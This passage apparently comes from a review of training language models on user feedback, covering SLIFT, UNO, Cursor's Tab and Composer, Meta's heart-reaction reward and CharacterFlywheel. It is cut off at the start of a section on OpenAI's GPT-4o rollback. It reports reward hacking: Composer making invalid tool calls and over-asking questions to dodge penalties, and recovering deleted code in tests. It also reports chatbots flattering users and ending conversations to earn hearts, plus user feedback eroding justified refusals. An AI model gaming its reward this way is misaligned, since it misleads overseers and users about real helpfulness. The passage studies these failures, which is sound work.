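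The model itself classified only 19% of the points in real users' replies as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. If these classifications are roughly right, training on whole replies mostly teaches a model things it shouldn't apply to everyone.

Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with other methods on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. The scores are averages over held-out tasks.

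| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Copying preferred answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Self-distillation on whole replies | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, first adapter only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method barely helped one model and made the other worse. SLIFT did better on both, but the distinction between Fix and Spec may not be the main reason. Ministral scored 51.1 when it learned from both Fixes and Specs through the first adapter, compared with 51.4 from Fixes alone. Discarding the Null points or penalising drift may have mattered more. The second adapter added another 1.8 points for Ministral and 4.0 for Qwen, but it requires extra computation for each answer.

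The gains were smaller with real users' replies. Trained on 15,000 examples from WildChat, Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while MMLU-Pro didn't change. Its win rate against the original answers in WildChat rose by only about one point. The reward model that Peng and colleagues had trained on WildChat reactions judged that last comparison.

UNO, a system by Wang, Su and colleagues, handles unreliable replies differently. It turns each complaint into rules for a better answer and has the model rewrite its answer to follow them. It then groups similar conversations and checks whether the model could have predicted the rules without the user's reply. If the predictions are close, UNO trains an adapter on the rewrites. If they aren't, the complaints may contain new information or just noise, and the model can't distinguish the two. In that case, UNO trains an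 adapter to criticise the model's drafts instead of changing how it writes them.

This caution helped on MemoryBench, where UNO beat the untrained model by 0.8 to 6.1 points in all eight comparisons (two models on four kinds of task). Ordinary DPO on the same rewrites did worse than no training in five of the eight, and so did training the model to copy them. In the worst case, DPO lowered a score from 46.5 to 32.6. The drawback is that UNO changes how the model writes most readily when the model could almost have guessed the feedback, and it treats the complaints the model could learn most from as suspect.

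### Learning one person's preferences

A preference that would be wrong to apply to everyone can still be useful for the person who expressed it. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding the persona to the trained model's prompt. With the persona, o3 judged the model's answers better suited to the user in 62.5% of comparisons, up from 54.6% without it. The untrained Llama gained only 1.6 points from its persona, so training had taught the model to use the persona. The trained model's win rate on instruction following fell slightly with the persona, from 45.5% to 44.5%.

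Self-distillation can instead put a user's preferences into the model's parameters. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on interactions with a simulated user, played by Qwen3-8B, who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. The trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When they reversed the simulated user's preferences, the model adapted again. However, Qwen3-8B also judged the results, and it was instructed to consider only style and ignore factual accuracy.

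In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have the model keep a list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and revise it as evidence accumulates. The teacher and student both get the list, but only the teacher gets the user's next message. The best version, which also keeps summaries of past conversations, beat self-distillation on the raw history by 0.4 to 6.5 points across nine comparisons.

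Most of the benefit still came from the basic method, self-distillation on the raw history. In a test of predicting which flights users would choose, it raised accuracy from about 41% for untrained models to between 62% and 74%, and the best version reached 65% to 75%. When the model kept its notes as a single summary that it repeatedly rewrote, it did worse than with the raw history in six of the nine comparisons, because early errors persisted and recent messages displaced older preferences that were still valid.

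In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scores every user reply as +1, 0 or −1. It also extracts a short hint for self-distillation, but only when the reply contains a useful correction. In the main test, three simulated users shared one model, and the researchers counted the sessions it needed before its first answers reliably suited each user. The model took an average of 10.3 sessions when trained with both signals, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with self-distillation alone.

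The preferences in that test were simple. For example, a simulated teacher wanted friendly comments, which the researchers detected from phrases such as "well done!". When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions. Two systems that stored notes about the user and left the model unchanged took 15.1, so for a single user, training was barely faster than keeping notes.

Simulated users probably make all such methods look better than they are. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the user's first reply in each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users met all three conditions in 97.0% of tasks and real users in 50.4%. Matching the two sets by task type hardly narrowed the gap.

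Adapting to one person also removes the protection of averaging feedback over many users. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. If a user keeps objecting to justified refusals, the teacher may treat each complaint as guidance, and the student will learn to refuse less. The researchers suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt but didn't test this.

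### When the user writes the better answer

All of these methods rely on the model to work out what the user's reply implies. Sometimes the user instead edits the model's output until it is right. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected such edits from programmers at Tencent Cloud who used a tool that suggests code as they type.

Echo records the code before and after the cursor when a code-completion tool makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats the code now between those two parts as what the tool should have suggested. A language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove unsuitable examples. After the tool was trained on the remaining examples, its acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

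For this kind of work, the finished code is a better training target than a rewrite based on a complaint, because it can contain knowledge that the model lacked. But the researchers go too far in calling it "irrefutable ground truth". A programmer may leave a bug in the code or plan to come back to it later. If the programmer accepted a faulty suggestion without noticing, the tool could learn its own mistake.

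## Accepted and rejected code suggestions at Cursor

Echo had to wait for the programmer to finish the code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, uses a simpler training signal, which is whether the programmer accepted a suggestion. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the editor became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor built both models discussed here, Tab and Composer, before the sale.

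Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model either suggests an edit, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key, or shows nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The code alone is often not enough to predict the next edit, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing as well as what to suggest.

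### When a suggestion is worth showing

Jackson and colleagues explain their reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing. A suggestion with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average.

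If Cursor wanted to interrupt people less, it could raise the penalty for a rejection to 0.75. The expected reward would become $1.5p-0.75$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%, so the model would learn to withhold a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted. In general, if the reward is $a$ for an acceptance and $-c$ for a rejection, the threshold is $c/(a+c)$. Cursor has to choose $a$ and $c$ itself, since users' behaviour doesn't determine them. The choice depends on how many wrong suggestions Cursor thinks a programmer should put up with for each right one, and a threshold of 25% allows up to three.

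The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. If size didn't count, the model could probably get a high reward by finishing single words, which are easy to guess but save little typing.

An older way to avoid showing bad suggestions is to add a separate filter without changing the model. Jackson and colleagues describe one that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, the characters before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor's researchers guess that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

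Cursor trains the model that writes the suggestions, rather than a filter that can only block them. The model can use everything it has learned about code and can replace a poor suggestion with a better one. The advantage of a filter is that a mistake in training it can't make the underlying model worse at writing code.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, built a newer filter from industrial data. They found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted more suggestions in the past. This history is useful for choosing which developers to interrupt with a suggestion. But it also means a rejection partly reflects who received the suggestion, which is noise when training a model to write better code.

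### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with the policy gradient and bases the reward for each suggestion directly on the user's response, giving 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. If the model makes a certain kind of suggestion 100 times and users accept 20, the rewards add up to 15 − 20 = −5, so training makes such suggestions rarer. If users accept 30, the rewards add up to 22.5 − 17.5 = 5, and the suggestions become more common. Showing no suggestion has a reward of 0, so it becomes more likely only when the alternatives become less likely. Cursor also can't learn from it whether the user would have accepted a suggestion, so the model has to keep some randomness and occasionally show suggestions it would usually withhold.

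The policy gradient averages over actions chosen by the current model, so the data has to be on-policy. If yesterday's model made a certain suggestion half the time and today's makes it 5% of the time, yesterday's log contains it ten times too often. The log may also have few examples of what today's model does instead. Developers can reweight old data to correct for this, but the estimate gets noisier the more the two models differ.

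Cursor avoids the problem by giving users a new version of Tab several times a day. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. On average, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

Other developers can copy Cursor's method, but they don't have its user traffic. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt by developers of reinforcement learning software. They modified an open-source coding assistant to record a rejection if the user made another edit or didn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule also records a rejection when a programmer is still considering the suggestion after 10 seconds.

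There were too few users to provide the feedback for training, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. A model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters scored 6.5. Because the same kind of score was used for both training and testing, the experiment shows that the training software works but not that programmers would prefer the trained model's suggestions.

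### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.

For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. Users benefit from fewer interruptions, which the threshold reward is designed to produce. But a filter that only removed 21 suggestions users would have rejected would produce nearly the same figures, so they don't show that the new model writes better code. They also don't measure whether the accepted code was correct or saved time.

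Acceptance seems to reflect how useful programmers find a tool. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared GitHub Copilot's usage data with programmers' survey answers. The productivity that programmers reported was more closely related to the acceptance rate than to measures of how much accepted code persisted, possibly because a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer then rewrites it.

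*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured programmers' performance as well as their opinions. It gave 243 participants, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve programming tasks, and checked their solutions with hidden tests. Some participants worked without a model and the others used one of seven. How often people accepted suggestions or copied code from a chat was related to how helpful they found the model, but not to how well they did. Models that scored higher on standard coding benchmarks made people more productive. For these short tasks, benchmark scores were a better guide to a model's usefulness than how often users accepted its code.

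### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Tab suggests one edit at a time, while Composer is an agent that works on a whole request by reading files, running commands and changing code in several places. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer's main training consists of further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, mostly in simulated coding environments.

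Cursor also trains on real users, which it calls real-time RL. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests and releases the new version if the results haven't got much worse.

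Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits persist in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The improvements in the first two measures are small. If they are relative changes and 80 of every 100 edits persisted before, about 82 would persist afterwards. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Some of the drop in complaints may have come from faster responses rather than better code.

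These measures may also be close to what the model was trained to improve. Cursor hasn't published the full reward. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, declined to describe the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, but he said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two signs of whether an agent did its job, which Cursor uses to test changes to the software around its models. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods of time. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply. If the user moves on to the next feature, the agent probably did its job, and if the user pastes in an error message, it probably didn't. An error message is much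 easier to interpret than most complaints in chat logs.

### Whether good code is what persists

*SWE-chat* shows how the persistence of code can be a misleading signal. For this Stanford study, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In about two-fifths of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). The researchers call this "vibe coding".

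| Type of session | Agent's code that reached a commit | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 0.47 |
| Human and agent both wrote code | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Human wrote all the code | n/a | 0.12 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions that introduced the most vulnerabilities. An automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and different types of session may have involved different work. Baumann and colleagues also note that vibe coders may keep more code because they check it less. If so, rewarding a model for edits that persist would give the highest rewards in the sessions where users check the code least.

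Persistence is also hard to measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, code from Devin, an autonomous agent, appeared to need changing sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. Only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed a significant difference after they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

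The same problem could affect an A/B test of Composer. A programmer who deletes a file of thousands of lines has made only one decision, so counting each line separately would make the result look far more precise than it is.

By contrast, code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than human-written code. That could mean the agents' code was good, or that nobody needed or wanted to change it.

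Studies of whole projects also leave it unclear whether the code is good. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor. Automatic warnings about the code increased in 16 of 20 categories, and those about complexity rose from 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month. These figures aren't adjusted for the amount of code, so part of the increase may come from people writing more code.

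Cursor reports more favourable results from a study of organisations that used its editor. After its agent became the default, they merged 39% more pull requests than the trend in a comparison group would predict. The share they later reversed didn't change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. Both studies could be right, because teams rarely reverse a change just for making the code more complicated. But neither isolates the effect of training on users' feedback.

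### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor describes two cases of reward hacking in Composer. Both resemble Tab's choice between making a risky suggestion and staying silent, but Cursor created the safe option in Composer by accident.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer therefore received a negative reward when it failed a hard task with valid calls, but not when it made an invalid call, so training made invalid calls relatively more likely on tasks that it would probably fail. Cursor describes the invalid calls as deliberate, though the policy gradient could produce this pattern without the model intending it. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

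In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions where it would otherwise have made risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a flaw in the reward, asking more of them never became a disadvantage. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward to stop the decline.

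It isn't obvious how often a coding agent should ask for clarification. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or objected in about half. Asking more often might have prevented some of those interruptions and objections.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and object when the model doesn't help. Each attempted hack therefore becomes a kind of "bug report".

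Other evidence from Cursor partly supports this. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that tests with real users catch problems an automatic grader misses, such as answers that look correct but feel worse to developers. Cassano says a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and will then try tricks that earn a higher reward there. Training on real sessions avoids the difference between simulated and real use.

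However, Cursor's examples don't show that users are necessary to expose hacks. Cursor discovered the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which it could also have done in a simulation. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two hacks that Cursor caught in simulated tasks with automated monitoring tools. In these tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. In one case, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of an outside library.

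The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Both of Composer's hacks arose because it didn't, and customers had to deal with the resulting behavior until Cursor fixed the reward.

Users can object only to what they notice. A programmer who asks for a change and gets an unnecessary question will notice immediately. But if the agent writes code that works and also lets an attacker read the database, the programmer may keep it and ask for the next feature. Users would then keep more of the agent's code and complain less, so the insecure code would look like an improvement. User feedback can expose behaviour that interferes with people's work, but Cursor still needs tests and code review to find hidden defects.

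### Longer tasks and fewer verdicts

When Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a complete result. For example, a programmer might judge two finished features in an afternoon instead of reacting to 40 edits.

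A programmer can judge a feature better after trying the finished version than after looking at a single edit. But that judgment doesn't identify which of hundreds of steps made the feature work or fail. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. For example, if Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake barely affects the final reward.

Cursor's solution for Composer 2.5 was a form of self-distillation. It adds a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong, and trains the model to behave without the hint as it would have with it. Methods that learn from chat logs take the hint from the user's reply, but Cursor constructs it, so the training no longer depends on the user to explain the mistake.

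Longer tasks also make it harder to keep the data on-policy. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor replaces the model every five, the user will be judging an outdated version. Cassano says Cursor is trying to shorten the update cycle for now but will eventually have to lengthen it as tasks get longer.

Even with short tasks, each user provides little information. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and reward the better attempts. A real user normally makes a request once, so a bad outcome may only mean that the request was difficult. Cursor needs large batches of sessions to average out differences in difficulty, and longer tasks will make those batches slower to collect.

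Cursor also cannot build a model from scratch this way, because people won't use an agent, or give it feedback, until it is good. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for training Composer, calls learning from real users the "cherry on top" of the simulated training.

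## Heart reactions as a reward at Meta

Cursor can see whether a programmer used a suggestion. People who ask Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, for advice usually just read the answer, so Meta learns what they thought of it only if they give feedback. Han and colleagues built a reward from heart reactions, which users give by pressing and holding a message. Training on this reward increased the number of hearts, but it also made the chatbot less helpful and too quick to say goodbye.

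### Why hearts rather than thumbs

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to train on and related to long-term satisfaction. They used retention, meaning whether a new user was still active between days 8 and 14, as a stand-in for satisfaction. They estimated how users' reactions on the first day related to the odds of retention, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts they sent and images they requested that day.

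The odds are the chance that a user stays divided by the chance that they leave. The last column applies each odds ratio to a hypothetical baseline retention of 30%.

| Share of first-day answers with this reaction | Odds ratio for a 10-point increase | Retention, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention. This fits a pattern in social media feeds, where reactions that take more effort tend to be more valuable for retention, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a report on an industry workshop. But Han and colleagues give no margins of error for the odds ratios, so the link may not be stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up. Thumbs-down was also about as closely linked to leaving as hearts were to staying.

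### What retention can and can't show

A friendly person with plenty of free time may give more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the chatbot writes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of experts from 15 online platforms, who broadly agreed that correlations between user feedback and later use are likely to be biased for this reason. The paper cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where methods that relied on users' ordinary behaviour, without the randomised comparison, often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. Adjusting for the number of prompts removes some of this bias from Meta's figures, but not the bias from differences in personality or in what people want from a chatbot.

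Suppose, though, that hearts did cause retention exactly as the odds ratio suggests. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so a 10-point increase is a hundred times the usual rate. Meta's best live result raised the rate by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%. That is 0.0028 of a 10-point step, which would multiply the odds of retention by

$$1.08^{0.0028}\approx 1.0002.$$

With 30% retention, about 5 more users in 100,000 would stay. The correlation may be a reason to choose hearts over another button, but not to expect that earning more hearts would noticeably increase retention.

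Deliberately raising a signal can also break its link with retention. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a correlation between activity after 7 days and after 60, then sends notifications every 7 days. More people open the app on day 7, but they do so because of the notification, so their activity no longer shows that they like the product.

Retention doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit, either. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they really want. In this model, some changes to a platform increase engagement while making users less happy, and engagement can climb steadily until users abruptly quit.

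A direct test of retention would give the heart-trained chatbot to a random group of users for several months and count how many stayed. Han and colleagues report only the change in hearts. Most experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction, but they named changes to content quality as an exception. When Facebook removed some quality measures from certain users' feeds, including one against clickbait, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A chatbot that becomes more charming and less helpful might also increase activity at first and reduce it later.

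### Predicting a rare event

A reward model trained on the raw data could be 99.9% accurate by predicting that nobody gives a heart. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, or 100,000 of one million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer and a label for whether the answer got a heart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label.

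Resampling changes what the predicted probabilities mean. Let $p$ be the real chance that an answer gets a heart and $p'$ its chance in the resampled data. If the developers keep every answer with a heart and a share $w$ of the rest, the odds change by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{w}\times\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \frac{1}{w}=\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999}\approx 111.$$

Copying each answer with a heart 111 times would have the same effect. A perfectly trained reward model would then give these predictions:

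| Real chance of a heart | Predicted probability after resampling |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.2% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 52.9% |

Resampling doesn't change how the reward model ranks answers, but it does raise the predicted odds of a heart. To recover an answer's actual odds of getting a heart, a developer has to divide the predicted odds by 111. Resampling also changes the gaps between scores. An answer with twice the usual chance of a heart is actually 0.1 percentage points ahead of a typical answer, but 8.2 points ahead after resampling. This difference matters if a developer adds the score to other rewards.

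The trained model scored an answer with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. But the two answers usually came from different conversations. Hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bonded with the chatbot, so the model could do well partly by recognising the kind of conversation.

Han and colleagues studied this problem using a public dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of answers. They randomly deleted one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining single labels. It ranked new pairs only 3% less accurately than a model trained on full pairs. But as in the tests of KTO, the single labels were artificial, and they were spread evenly over all kinds of request, unlike real users' heart reactions.

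The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

### Forecasts for ten earlier models

Before training a chatbot on the new reward, the researchers checked whether it could predict how users would react to a whole model. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average reward scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

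With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is strong. Meta could use such a score to reject a new model before any user tries it. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because it mainly reflects a positive tone. They warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

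### Three rewards with separate prompts

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. They used the heart reward and two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-reward answer more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift.

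Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At the highest setting, hearts made up 23% of the total weight.

Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the heart model gave low scores to even justified ones. Han and colleagues tried using a small classifier to remove unsafe conversations from the model's training data, but this barely helped. They left those conversations in and relied on the safety reward to correct the problem.

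Because the prompts were kept separate, the heart model picked the best of four replies to a casual message without using the helpfulness model's scores, so a sweet but useless reply could be chosen. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward hearts only when the reply also scores high on helpfulness.

### More hearts and less help

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness scores come from the reward model, and the safety figures from separate sets of test prompts.

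| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unjustified refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

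Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The heart model's scores had risen by 18% and 33%. It therefore overestimated both gains but ranked the versions correctly, even though they had now been trained to raise its score.

The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but that calculation treats every prompt as independent. Because one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, the true interval is probably wider and may include zero. The 28% gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

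Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale where only differences between scores count. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those differences into preference rates. For answers with each version's average score, it predicts that an annotator would prefer the original's about 52% of the time over the lower-weight version's, and about 56% of the time over the most heavily trained version's.

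The cause of the drop is less clear. Hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated overall, and Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a fixed training budget, in which more emphasis on one reward leaves less for the others. If they are right, adding almost any third reward would have lowered helpfulness somewhat. They could have tested this by training a version with an unrelated third reward, but they didn't.

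The safety results are also hard to interpret. Both heart-trained versions gave more unsafe answers and fewer unjustified refusals than the original, as expected from a reward that gives refusals lower scores. But tripling the weight on hearts didn't make safety worse, and the paper doesn't give the number of test prompts.

### A warmer tone and too many goodbyes

The most visible change was in tone. The versions trained on heart reactions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about as long. In one example where a user thanks the chatbot, the original version tells them to take care and have a wonderful day, while the trained version wishes them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity".

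The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The paper breaks the results down by kind of request but not by kind of user, so the gain could come from many people occasionally giving a heart or from a few people giving many.

Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The heart-trained versions said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye after each message. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical phrase.

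The mistake is similar to reading too much into the retention figures. People who have had a good conversation tend to say goodbye and leave a heart, but ending a conversation early doesn't make it good. A reward for longer conversations, like Chai's, would have pushed the chatbot to prolong them instead.

Goodbyes explain only a little of the 28% gain. The share of answers containing one rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if every extra goodbye had doubled its answer's chance of getting a heart, total hearts would have risen by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as reward hacking. People who want companionship may really prefer warmer replies, but those replies may leave out follow-up questions that would help people solve a problem.

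### Other ways to use reactions at Meta

In a second Meta paper from July 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements. Advertisers had often tested several texts for the same ad, with the same image and target audience, so the researchers could compare click rates without mistaking a more receptive audience for a better text. They paired these texts, labelled the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. A model trained to predict each text's click rate separately was worse at ranking similar texts.

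In a 10-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model trained to imitate well-written ads. Thousands of people may see each ad's text, while normally only one user reads a chatbot answer, so Meta has far more evidence about an ad than about a single answer. Clicks don't always lead to purchases, but Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases were too rare to give a steady signal.

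*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper on chatbots, gives users' reactions a smaller role. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed these versions between January 2024 and April 2025, so the work wasn't necessarily a response to the experiment with hearts.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers for how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within 10 minutes. They kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and used them only to help choose which generated answers to include in the training data. They decided against using any of these predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

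- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the reward model preferred long answers to questions.
- They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the use.
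- Reward models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed and too little to the latest answer.

The first two would explain why Han and colleagues' chatbot asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. The other two are versions of the problem that their experiment with deleted answers was too artificial to rule out.

Annotators' judgements didn't prevent over-optimisation either. The reward model for user conversations rated version 12's answers better than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually large lead. The one for internal test conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, users who chatted with the characters chatted 2.9% less than with the previous version. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

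They also found that a model can learn unwanted behaviour from the chat logs themselves. In one test, they removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They therefore cleaned up the training conversations as well as the reward.

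Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, with active users using the characters up to 19.4% more. Some of the improvement came from new features such as image generation. Each test lasted seven days and measured only how often and how much people used the characters, so the results don't show whether users were better off or how many would have kept using them for months.

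## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Meta tried its heart reward in a live test and measured how much it reduced helpfulness. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and released it to everyone. ChatGPT became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The update also included other changes, so the new reward was probably only part of the cause.

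### Five days in April

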